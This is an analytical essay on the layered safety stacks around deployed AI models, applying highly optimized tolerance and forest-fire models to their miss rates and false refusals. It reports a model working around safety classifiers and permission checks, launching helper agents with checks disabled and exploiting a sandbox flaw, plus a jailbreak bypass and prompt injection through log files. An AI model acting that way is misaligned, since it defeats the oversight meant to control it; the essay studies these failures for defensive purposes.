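# Robust-yet-fragile tradeoffs in the safety layers around deployed AI systems

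## Safety layers and the claim that they are robust yet fragile

A safety layer is any mechanism meant to stop a harmful input, output or action of an AI system. Companies that offer AI models to the public put several layers, together called a stack, around each model because no known layer catches everything. The most familiar layers are filters that screen what users type, but a stack can also include training that teaches the model to refuse, limits on what the model may do with software tools, and people who review suspicious conversations afterwards.

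Engineers call a system robust yet fragile when it tolerates the disturbances they designed it for but is highly sensitive to some others. Highly optimized tolerance, a theory from physics and control engineering, holds that optimization can produce this combination. Whether the description fits AI safety layers matters because developers now rely on those layers when they release models with dangerous abilities.

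### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (an AI model that can run commands and edit files) to find out why a company's server keeps rejecting logins, and attaches a log file. In a fully equipped system, seven safety layers can apply to this request, though their order varies and many products lack some of them.

The input filter checks each request before the model answers. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. It scores the request for each kind of harm and blocks the request if any score exceeds a set threshold. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as typical filters. Both rely on predefined categories, such as self-harm or hate speech, and a finite set of labelled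 examples, which limits what they can catch.

If the request passes, the model may still decline it. Developers produce this trained refusal by rewarding the model for turning down certain requests and answering others. The training examples are only a small sample of an effectively unlimited range of conversations, as Ramnauth and colleagues point out, so the resulting guarantee is statistical.

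While processing a request, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that runs on these numbers instead of on text. It adds little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and it may catch a request whose wording hides its meaning if the model has worked that meaning out. Probes depend on a steady link between activations and harm. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that interpretability-based methods might fail where safety-relevant behavior has no stable internal representation.

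An output filter then screens the answer, often while the model is still writing it. It can stop a harmful answer to a question that looked harmless.

So far the system has only produced text. To repair the server, the agent has to act, for example by restarting a program or changing a table of passwords. Before each command runs, a gate on tool actions checks it against rules or asks the user for permission. Commands that pass run inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that can reach only some files and network connections. The sandbox blocks forbidden connections for every program, without judging whether a command is harmful.

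Human review usually comes afterwards, so it is generally too late to stop the first harmful act. Staff look at conversations flagged by an automated monitor, and they can close accounts or ask for a better filter.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one deployed safety stack in some detail in 2026. In June it released a new model to a small group of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the general public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. It added the safeguards because the model could find and exploit software flaws well enough to be of great use to attackers. The current version, presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keeps the same division.

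The main new layer in June was a set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers (Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5, 2026). At launch, a flagged request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice about the switch (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company later moved flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 (Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*). The Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request again. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the log file in the example above could trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

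For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell four categories apart:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes looking for flaws that other available tools could also find.
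- **Benign use** includes debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic aims to block all prohibited or high-risk requests. It expects many low-risk requests to pass, but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them, along with some benign ones, as a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

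Within days, researchers at Amazon bypassed this arrangement with a prompting technique that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. According to Anthropic, the bypass reached only into the safety margin, since every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Access returned on July 1.

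The model's safety training, controls on who may use which version, and offline monitoring back up the classifiers. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer monitoring layer called self-assessment. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and the model answers it with a brief verdict on the conversation, including a priority score for human review.

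The layers that govern a model's actions have failed in rare cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September versions, reports that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or malfunctioning permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

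### Misses, false refusals and the case for stacking

The miss rate of a layer, or of a whole stack, is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Measuring it requires knowing which cases were harmful, which nobody knows for certain in live traffic. Zhang and colleagues compare self-assessment with a stronger classifier. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The resulting miss rates of 22% and 6% are relative to the stronger classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that neither flagged.

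A false refusal occurs when a layer blocks a harmless request or action. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. It deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

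For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals. A better classifier can ease this tradeoff. Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin than Fable 5, yet according to Anthropic, its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

A miss rate also depends on what comes in. The hazard distribution is how likely each kind of harmful event is, and designers have to work from an estimate of it. If a share $q(h)$ of the harmful cases is of kind $h$, and the stack misses a fraction $m(h)$ of that kind, the overall miss rate is

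$$M = \sum_h q(h)\,m(h).$$

Consider a hypothetical stack of safety layers that misses 1% of familiar attacks and 90% of one unfamiliar kind. If the unfamiliar kind makes up 1% of attacks, the overall miss rate is about 1.9%, which looks good. If attackers learn of the gap and half of all attacks become unfamiliar, the miss rate rises to 45.5%, even though the stack hasn't changed. Unlike storms or worn-out parts, attackers can choose the kinds of attack that a system handles badly.

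Since no single layer suffices, developers rely on defense in depth, placing several protections in series so that one can catch what another lets through. Dung and Mai trace the idea to safety engineering, where the Swiss cheese model usually illustrates it. In this model, each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

The arithmetic behind it is attractive. Let three layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, and let harm require that all three miss. If the layers fail independently, so that one layer's miss says nothing about whether another misses the same case, the stack misses

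$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Three mediocre layers then beat a single layer that misses 1%. Dung and Mai extend the sum to ten such layers, which would all fail together once in ten billion cases. They then assume the opposite, that every layer fails in exactly the same cases. Now the ten layers miss 10%, just as one would.

Real stacks presumably lie somewhere between having fully independent layers and having layers that all miss the same cases. A three-layer stack's miss rate is always the first layer's miss rate, times the second layer's miss rate on the cases the first one missed, times the third layer's miss rate on the cases that got past both. If the first layer misses 10% of cases and the second and third each miss half of what reaches them, the stack misses 2.5%. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected from three independent layers with 10% miss rates, yet each layer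 could still show a 10% miss rate when tested alone. Researchers therefore have to test whole stacks to measure how independent AI safety layers are.

Stacking independent safety layers multiplies their miss rates, so fewer harmful requests get through. It also increases false refusals, because a harmless request has to get past every layer. Three such layers that each block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 3% of them. A developer who wants to add a layer without annoying more users has to loosen the others.

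### The claim as four premises

The claim that AI safety layers are robust yet fragile breaks down into four premises.

1. Developers optimize safety layers against the failures they anticipate, with limited resources.
2. Such optimization makes the stack more sensitive to failures that they did not anticipate, or to flaws in the layers themselves.
3. The failures that remain are rare but severe.
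4. Adding more layers of the same kind does not remove them.

Developers' own documents can do much to settle the first premise. Evidence for it includes lists of harm categories, classifiers trained on a reported bypass, and open statements about accepting more false refusals in order to release sooner. The premise would be weaker if most of a stack's protection came from layers that need no list of hazards, such as a sandbox or a block on a whole subject. "Optimize" also has a looser meaning in everyday use than in mathematics. A team that patches filters as reports come in is responding to known hazards, but it may be far from the best possible use of its budget, so a theorem about optimal designs may tell us little about its stack.

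The second premise is the hardest to test because it is about a change. A comparison of the filter before and after tuning, at the same rate of false refusals, would support it if misses fell on familiar attacks and rose on unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar attack that beats a well-tuned filter does not support it, since the same attack might have beaten the untuned filter too. If misses fall on both kinds of attack, the premise fails for that layer, even if they fall much faster on the familiar kind. It also fails if a filter goes from missing 50% of familiar attacks to missing 1% and still misses 60% of unfamiliar ones, because the gap has widened without the filter getting worse at either kind.

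Flaws in the layers require a different comparison, between the harm a broken or deceived layer caused and the harm that would have occurred without it. The result depends on whether the model would still have been released without the layer. Fable 5 would have been more dangerous to release without its classifiers, but Anthropic would probably not have released it to the public at all. When a layer makes a wider release possible, the public also comes to depend on that layer.

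The best evidence for the third premise would be a long record of losses in which a few incidents account for most of the harm. A record of many small, narrow failures and no large ones would count against it, if the record were long enough for large ones to have occurred. Developers do not yet have either kind of record. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models (prompts that get around the safeguards) and some narrow harmful ones, but it is most concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers before launch and found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results could mean that such failures are rare or that patient attackers will find them.

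The fourth premise depends on the conditional miss rates. It gains support if an added filter catches few of the cases that earlier filters missed, and loses support if the stack's miss rate falls roughly as the simple product predicts. Whoever runs the test has to define "the same kind" beforehand, for instance as layers that examine the same text or that learned from the same examples. Otherwise a defender could say that any layer that helped was of a different kind, and no result could count against the premise.

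Some of the premises can also be true while others are false. For example, severe failures could remain despite extra filters even if tuning had never made any layer worse. The stack would still be unreliable, but optimization would not be the cause, and tuning the filters less would not help.

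## Highly optimized tolerance and the forest fire model

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle introduced highly optimized tolerance, or HOT, in 1999. In their main example, a toy model, a forester plants trees on a grid, knowing that a spark will land somewhere, and tries to have as many trees as possible survive the fire. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not represent any real system and has little to do with forest management. They use it because it seems to be the simplest setting in which design produces both robustness and fragility.

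In an AI safety stack, the model's sparks can represent attacks or errors, and its burnt trees can represent harm. Firebreaks represent whatever a developer gives up for protection, including useful answers lost to false refusals.

### Planting the forest

The forest is a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds one tree. A single spark lands on one site. If the site is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire burns the whole cluster, meaning every tree it can reach by moving up, down, left or right from tree to tree. The yield $Y$ is the average share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards:

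$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle.$$

Here $\rho$ is the density, the share of sites the forester planted, and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share of sites that burns. Planting more trees raises the density but also joins clusters together, so each fire burns more.

Sparks are more likely in some places than in others. In Carlson and Doyle's example, the probability of a spark decreases away from the top left corner like the tail of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A spark is more than $10^{20}$ times likelier in the top left corner than in the bottom right. The forester knows this distribution, for instance from past fires.

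Suppose the forester ignores it and plants at random. At low density the clusters are small, a spark burns almost nothing, and the yield is close to the density. This changes near the critical density, about 0.59 on a large square grid, where a single cluster first stretches across the whole forest. Let $P_\infty$ be the share of sites in that spanning cluster. A spark hits it with probability $P_\infty$ and then burns a share $P_\infty$ of the forest, so on a very large grid

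$$Y = \rho - P_\infty^2.$$

At a density of 0.9, nearly all trees belong to the spanning cluster and the yield is only about $0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$. The best random forest has roughly the critical density, so its yield cannot be much above 0.59.

A forester who chooses where each tree goes can do far better. Carlson and Doyle tried two methods. The first fills the grid with trees except along straight firebreaks, and uses a computer search to find the best number and positions of firebreaks. The second starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always on the site that gives the highest expected yield. It examines only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, yet it produces compact patches of trees separated by clear firebreaks, with yields above 0.9. Nothing special happens as the density passes 0.59. With both methods, firebreaks are closer together where sparks are common, so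 the patches are small there and larger where sparks are rare.

### The best size for a patch

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a smooth version of the model, in which patches can have any size instead of a whole number of grid sites. They measure all areas as shares of the whole forest and use these symbols:

- $d$ is the number of dimensions, which is 2 for a forest.
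- $p(\mathbf{r})$ is the probability density of a spark at the location $\mathbf{r}$.
- $s(\mathbf{r})$ is the size of the patch that contains $\mathbf{r}$.
- $a$ is the cost of one unit of firebreak length, in lost yield.
- $g$ is a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches.

The firebreak around a patch of size $s$ costs $agd\,s^{(d-1)/d}$. In two dimensions that is $2ag\sqrt{s}$. For a square patch with $g = 1$, this comes to half the perimeter times $a$, because neighboring patches share their firebreaks. Dividing by the patch's size gives a firebreak cost of $agd\,s^{-1/d}$ per unit of area. The forester also expects to lose $p\,s$ per unit of area to fire, since a spark at $\mathbf{r}$ burns the whole patch around it. Adding up both losses over the forest gives the yield:

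$$Y = 1 - \int p(\mathbf{r})\,s(\mathbf{r})\,d^dr - agd\int s(\mathbf{r})^{-1/d}\,d^dr.$$

Larger patches burn more but need less firebreak. At the best size, a small change in $s$ adds as much to one loss as it takes from the other. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero at each location gives $p = ag\,s^{-(d+1)/d}$, or

$$s(\mathbf{r}) = \left[\frac{ag}{p(\mathbf{r})}\right]^{d/(d+1)}.$$

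In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3. If sparks are 1,000 times rarer in one place than in another, the patches there should be 100 times as large. The forester leaves them large on purpose, because extra firebreaks would take away more yield than they would save on average. Putting the best patch sizes back into the formula for $Y$ shows that the yield lost to firebreaks is $d$ times the expected loss to fire. In two dimensions, firebreaks therefore account for two thirds of the total loss.

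The same rule determines how often fires of each size occur. Let $f(s)$ be the probability density of a fire of size $s$. Such a fire starts when a spark lands somewhere with patches of that size, so

$$f(s) = p\,\left|\frac{d^dr}{dp}\right|\left|\frac{dp}{ds}\right|,$$

where $d^dr$ is the area of land whose spark density lies between $p$ and $p + dp$. The rule for the best patch size gives the last factor:

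$$\left|\frac{dp}{ds}\right| = ag\,\frac{d+1}{d}\,s^{-(2+1/d)}.$$

The other two factors depend on where sparks fall. For Gaussian sparks in two dimensions, with spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ and a peak density $p_0$, the land where the spark density exceeds $p$ is an ellipse with area $2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y\ln(p_0/p)$. Differentiating this area gives $|d^2r/dp| = 2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y/p$. Multiplying by $p$ leaves a constant, and the result is

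$$f(s) = 3\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y\,ag\,s^{-5/2}.$$

This is a power law, in which the frequency of fires is proportional to a fixed power of their size. Power laws have heavy tails, so very large values are far more common than under a normal distribution. The sparks in this example follow a normal distribution, so the heavy tail comes entirely from the design. Other spark distributions with exponential tails give nearly the same result, while sparks with a power-law tail change the exponent. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, all patches should be the same size and there is no heavy tail. The result also assumes that the forester cares only about the average yield, since a risk-averse design would cut off the largest fires.

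Fire records usually show the share of fires that reach at least a given size. Integrating $f(s)$ gives this cumulative share, which falls as $s^{-(1+1/d)}$, or $s^{-3/2}$ for a forest. On a plot with logarithmic axes, it is a straight line with a slope of $-3/2$. Raising the minimum size tenfold makes the share about 32 times smaller. Newman and colleagues simulated forests of 128 by 128 sites and found slopes close to $-3/2$. Carlson and Doyle's earlier simulations gave a slope of about $-1$, possibly because they had too few data points.

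In these simulations, Newman and colleagues planted one tree at a time, and they report that this seems to come close to the true optimum. This partly answers the doubt about whether HOT applies to safety layers that developers improve patch by patch. Small improvements can be enough to produce a HOT design, at least if each step is based on the right hazard distribution, as in these simulations.

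### What the design is fragile to

Two neighboring patches are enough to show how a designed forest fails. Suppose one covers 0.1% of the forest and receives 2% of the sparks, while the other covers 10% and receives 0.2%. Sparks are 1,000 times denser in the small patch, and the large patch is 100 times as big, as the rule requires. Together they lose

$$0.02 \times 0.001 + 0.002 \times 0.1 = 0.00022,$$

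or 0.022% of the forest, in an average fire season with one spark.

If a single tree grows in the firebreak between the patches, the joined patch covers 10.1% of the forest and receives 2.2% of the sparks, so the expected loss rises about tenfold, to 0.222%. Fires from the frequent sparks, which the design had confined to a small area, can now spread to the large patch. Carlson and Doyle note that small changes like this do not alter the distribution of fires in a random forest.

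The other weakness appears when the sparks change. Suppose the firebreaks are intact but sparks land uniformly. The large patch then receives 10% of them instead of 0.2%, and the expected loss from that patch alone rises from 0.02% to 1% of the forest. The large patch was ten times less likely to burn than the small one under the sparks the forester planned for, but it is now 100 times more likely to burn. Carlson and Doyle find more generally that when uniform sparks hit a forest designed for Gaussian ones, the probability of a fire grows in proportion to its size. A random forest is not sensitive to this change, because its parts are alike on average.

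Even when sparks fall uniformly, the designed forest in these examples does better than an equally dense random one. Its expected loss cannot exceed the size of its largest patch, while the random forest loses most of its trees. The designed forest does worse than one planned for uniform sparks. HOT therefore supports the claim that optimization makes a system more sensitive to surprises, but the system can still be better off than it would have been without the design. This comparison also assumes that sparks fall by chance, whereas an arsonist with a map would light the largest patch every time.

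Both weaknesses, and so HOT's tradeoff, appear only when protection is scarce. On a grid of $N$ by $N$ sites, a firebreak one site wide uses $N$ of the $N^2$ sites, or a share of $1/N$. Manning, Carlson and Doyle point out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that this share is almost zero on a huge grid, so the forester could stop nearly all fires, wherever the sparks land, by cutting the forest into many small squares. They regard this as a flaw in the original grid model, since real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain.

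Carlson and Doyle conclude that HOT systems have four features: high yields that are robust to the uncertainty the systems were designed for, extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unplanned disturbances, specialized and structured layouts, and power laws. They call the power laws the "least consequential" of the four. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they again call structured layouts and robust-yet-fragile behavior the most important features.

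### Power laws without design

They are cautious partly because power laws also arise in systems that nobody designed. The best-known explanation is self-organized criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. According to this theory, many systems drift towards a critical point without anyone tuning them.

Their standard example is a sandpile on a grid. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) describes it in detail. Grains land one at a time on random sites. When a site holds four grains, it topples and sends one to each of its four neighbors, which may topple in turn. Grains leave the pile only at the edges. Eventually the pile reaches a state in which one more grain may do nothing or set off an avalanche across much of the grid, and avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law. Physicists have built a similar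 model of forest fires, in which trees grow back at random between fires.

Marković and Gros describe large events in self-organized criticality as random fluctuations amplified by chance. In HOT, large events result from a design that keeps common losses small and accepts large losses from rare disturbances. Critical clusters are ragged fractals that look alike at every scale, whereas HOT patches are compact and reflect the pattern of the sparks.

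The slopes of the power laws also provide a way to test HOT against models based on criticality. Manning and colleagues note that in systems with fewer dimensions, HOT gives steeper power laws, while criticality models give flatter ones. They say real data typically follow the HOT trend. Both theories must still predict the correct slope for forest fires.

### The fit to real fires

HOT did badly on this test at first. Newman and colleagues observed that the cumulative slope for real forest fires is about $-1/2$, far from the $-3/2$ of their solution. With a slope of $-1/2$, fires at least ten times a given size are only about three times rarer than fires of at least that size, so the largest fires do most of the damage.

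In 2005 Manning and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the smooth model, which treats patch size as changing gradually from one point to the next. That is reasonable where firebreaks are dense and patches are tiny, but large patches have sharp edges and differ greatly from their neighbors, and the records consist almost entirely of large events.

They prefer another HOT model, called PLR for probability, loss and resource, which has no map. It sorts fires into categories. Category $i$ has the probability $p_i$, receives an amount $r_i$ from a fixed budget, and causes a loss $l_i$ that shrinks roughly as $r_i^{-d}$. Minimizing the average loss gives

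$$r_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+d)} \quad\text{and}\quad p_i \propto l_i^{-(1+1/d)}.$$

This relation between probability and size is the same as in the smooth model, but the step from it to a fire record is different. If a record covers all sizes densely and evenly, the $p_i$ act as the density of fire sizes, and integrating them gives a cumulative share that falls as $l^{-1/d}$. In two dimensions the slope is $-1/2$, as in the data.

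The criticism of the smooth model is convincing, and Manning and colleagues support it with a one-dimensional model in which the slope changes from $-2$ for small fires to $-1$ for large ones. They also admit that they know of no clear case where the smooth model's slope fits real data. But the better slope depends on the extra assumption about the record. When the spark probability falls off quickly, a single optimized system has too few large events to satisfy that assumption. They suggest that real records mix many systems, each optimized separately, and leave a full analysis of these mixtures to later work. Because the theory can produce either slope depending on how one samples the fires, matching one of them gives it only modest support.

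Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, compared the PLR model with four sets of fire records. These cover 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service lands, 164 fires in Alaskan forests, 298 fires in the Australian Capital Territory, and 120 large fires in the western United States that researchers dated from tree rings. The curve they fitted for the number of fires of at least size $l$ is

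$$P(l) = A\left[(C+l)^{-1/2} - (C+L)^{-1/2}\right],$$

where $C$ and $L$ are the small and large size limits and $A$ adjusts for the number of fires. All four sets follow it closely. The self-organized criticality model has a slope of only about $-0.15$, which is much too flat.

Moritz and colleagues also studied Los Padres National Forest in California, where about 800 fires burned 9,900 square kilometers over 85 years. The median fire burned 0.8 square kilometers, and the mean was 12. The 15 largest fires, less than 2% of all fires, burned half of the total area, and the 124 largest burned 90%. Under a pure power law with a slope of $-3/2$, the largest 2% of fires would burn only about 27% of the area.

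To find out what produces this curve, the team ran HFire, a detailed simulator of terrain, weather, plant growth and fire spread, for 500 simulated years on a map of the Santa Monica Mountains. Apart from the two largest fires, the sizes matched the Los Padres record almost perfectly, even though HFire contains no optimization. Moritz and colleagues suggest that the vegetation on the map may already have adapted to fire over a long time, so that the simulator's input includes a kind of natural design. That is possible, but the match also shows that a model of ordinary fire physics can produce the curve without an optimization step. The team accepts that its results do not prove that HOT is the mechanism. It also holds that HOT can apply without optimization in the strict sense, which makes HOT harder to refute.

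Another HFire result is more relevant to fragility. When the team made a non-native grass the usual fuel in the years after a fire, fires spread more easily and the grass took over more land. Eventually most fires covered nearly the whole landscape, and the size distribution became flatter, with too many large fires. The grass invasion is close to what HOT means by an unplanned disturbance, although it happened in a simulation.

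Fits like these are also not decisive. Marković and Gros warn that other heavy-tailed distributions can pass for a power law over a limited range, and that a set of fires on US federal land does not follow a power law across its whole range. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* compares five distributions with the state's fire records, and all five capture the main shape. Fire losses clearly have heavy tails, but the records are not enough to identify the exact distribution, let alone the mechanism that produced it.

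The same caution applies to blackouts. Manning and colleagues report that the PLR model also agrees well with data on electric power outages and web file sizes. Carlson and Doyle had already used the power grid as an example, because its many connections and protective relays absorb most disturbances, but a small fault can occasionally cause cascading failures that cost billions of dollars. The case for HOT is stronger here than in a wild forest because engineers designed the grid, but that evidence comes from knowing how the grid works, and the slope adds little to it.

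### The power laws that HOT assumes

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, object that HOT produces a power law only because its assumptions already include several. In the general version of the model, the cost of a failure is a power of its size, and so is the cost of the resources that limit it to that size. Minimizing the total cost then makes the size of a failure proportional to $p^{-1/\gamma}$, where $p$ is its probability and $\gamma$ combines the two assumed powers. For the forest, $\gamma = 3/2$, which gives the same rule for patch sizes as before. The third assumption is the number of sites with each failure probability, which was also a power law in the Gaussian example, where the land area was proportional to $1/p$.

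Simkin and Roychowdhury then reduce their count from three to two. They show that if the number of sites settles at any positive value as $p$ approaches zero, large failures still follow a power law, with a density that falls as $s^{-(1+2\gamma)}$. For the forest that would be $s^{-4}$ instead of $s^{-5/2}$. The slope of the tail depends on how much land almost never receives a spark, which is the part of the hazard distribution a designer knows least about.

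They are right about the mathematics, but the objection weakens the forest model less than it might seem, because the model's two remaining power laws come from geometry: fires burn areas, and firebreaks run along edges. The objection matters more for AI safety layers, where no geometry connects the effort put into a filter with the harm that still gets through. HOT therefore predicts no particular slope for AI incidents, and a power law in a list of incidents would not show that optimization had caused it.

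Carlson and Doyle propose a more direct test. If a system's behavior changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged, or when specialized parts are replaced with more random ones, it is probably a HOT system. In one of their examples, water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (which rises with flow speed) of about 100,000, while in a rough, twisting pipe turbulence sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries far more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can remove that advantage. The equivalent experiment on a safety stack would be to slightly disturb one tuned layer, do the same to an untuned version, and compare how much each miss rate rises.

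## Five kinds of fragility, and whether fragility is conserved

Carlson and Doyle's planned forest can burn because of a fault in the defense, such as a tree growing in a firebreak, or because of a change in the world, such as sparks starting to land in different places. Both count as fragility in HOT. For AI safety layers, it helps to distinguish five kinds of fragility, since a developer who mistakes one for another may choose the wrong fix.

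*Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) defines fragility as large, harmful changes in particular properties of a system that result from specific, possibly small, variations in its surroundings or parts. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) adds that any claim of fragility has to name the system, the property and the disturbances. For example, a developer can check the claim that a filter's miss rate rises sharply when users write in Icelandic, whereas "this filter is fragile" leaves out the property and the disturbance.

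### The five kinds and how to tell them apart

An *accepted loss* is a large loss from a hazard that the designer knew about, judged rare, and did little to guard against. A developer might know that its input filter works poorly in Icelandic and still spend the whole labelling budget on languages with more users. If someone then obtains dangerous instructions in Icelandic, every layer has worked as planned. An accepted loss can be recognized from the developer's earlier estimates, which should include the hazard at roughly the frequency observed.

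With *changed hazards*, the hazard distribution no longer matches the designer's estimate. For example, a developer may have tuned a filter on conversations, but most of its traffic now comes from coding agents that read log files. The developer can test whether this shift explains a failure by calculating the overall miss rate, $M = \sum_h q(h)\,m(h)$, with the old miss rate $m(h)$ for each kind of harm and the new shares $q(h)$. If the result matches the miss rate the developer now observes, the layers work as well as before and the change in hazards explains the failure. If a kind of harm is new, the developer first has to measure its $m(h)$ by running examples through the old stack.

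A *flawed barrier* does not do what its designers specified. For instance, a software update might leave a permission check switched off for one tool. The test is to repair the flaw and replay the same traffic. The losses should disappear even though the hazards and the plan have not changed.

*Misdirected protection* stays active and causes harm itself. A monitor that freezes an agent halfway through replacing a company's passwords can lock out every employee, even if the agent was doing what its user wanted. Replaying the case with the monitor off would remove the harm, whereas switching off a flawed barrier would leave the harm unchanged or make it worse. Csete and Doyle's examples include autoimmune disease, in which immune cells attack the body they normally protect, and a toy robot that avoids obstacles. Without its control system the robot just rolls around, but a small bug in that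 system can make it steer toward obstacles.

In *adversarial search*, an opponent looks for whatever the system handles worst, for example by rewording a forbidden request thousands of times. Evaluators can measure the effect by giving two groups of testers the same number of attempts and letting only one group see which attempts got through. If that group breaks the stack far more often, the difference is due to search. Opponents can also take over machinery that a system needs. Viruses use a cell's own equipment for reading genes, and *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024), which Doyle co-wrote, calls the fragility of living things to such hijacking "devastatingly universal" because they share the same basic architecture. AI agents have a similar weakness. They receive both their orders and the material they work on as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a file or web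 page.

### Cases that seem to fit several kinds

These kinds can overlap, because accepted losses, flawed barriers and misdirected protection are types of weak point, while changed hazards and adversarial search are ways a threat can reach one.

The Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's classifiers were looking for a gap, so their bypass was a case of adversarial search. The weak point they found is harder to label. It could count as an accepted loss, since Anthropic had designed its safety margin for such cases. But the company then trained a new classifier to block the technique, as it would for a flaw. To choose between the two labels, we would need Anthropic's pre-launch estimate of how often such requests would get through.

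*Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes a simulation in which the hazards only seem to change. Small forests mutate, reproduce and compete for 1,000 places, as organisms would. "Tortoises" compete on their average yield over all possible sparks, and "hares" on their yield after a single spark. Because sparks seldom landed in one corner, the hares lost their firebreaks there, grew denser and took nearly all the places. Eventually a spark landed in that corner, and the hares died out except for a protected group of 50.

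This spark would have looked like a new hazard to the hares, but the spark distribution never changed, so the collapse was not caused by a changed hazard. It most resembles an accepted loss, though nobody chose to accept it. A developer who judges safety layers by last month's incidents could build up the same weakness without deciding to.

The third case is hypothetical. An attacker who can write to a company's log file adds a sentence about making nerve gas. A coding agent reads the file while repairing the company's broken logins, a classifier flags the sentence, and the system stops the agent's work. No harmful output has got through, but the logins stay broken. This is misdirected protection, because the repair would have gone ahead without the classifier. It is also adversarial search, because ordinary log files hardly ever contain such a sentence. A milder response to flagged files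 could address the first problem, and tighter control over who can write to log files could address the second.

### Common-cause failure, normal accidents and antifragility

Three older ideas are easy to confuse with these kinds of fragility. The first is common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for one shared reason. It concerns how many layers fail together, and a shared flaw, a change in hazards or a clever attacker can each cause it. Alderson and Doyle cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, which carried a backup flight computer. Shortly after launch, a software error crashed the backup and, moments later, the main computer. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4, and the rocket did not need it at that stage of the flight. A backup computer protects against a broken part but not against an error that both computers contain.

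The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term "normal accidents" in a 1984 book, using it for accidents that follow from the structure of a system and can happen even when every part works correctly. He expected them where parts interact in ways nobody planned for and events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. For example, suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records and post on a public forum. A gate that checks one action at a time approves both, and together they leak the records. Perrow's explanation doesn't depend on optimization, so even a system that nobody has tuned can have normal accidents.

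Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this line of thought to AI, arguing that tests of single components, such as a model's benchmark scores or its resistance to altered inputs, cannot establish that the whole system is safe. They also reject the idea that most disasters were unforeseeable. For example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the Challenger space shuttle's rubber seals before it exploded, but the organization did not act on it. Disasters like this are closer to losses an organization has accepted than to surprises, although the people who died had not accepted the risk.

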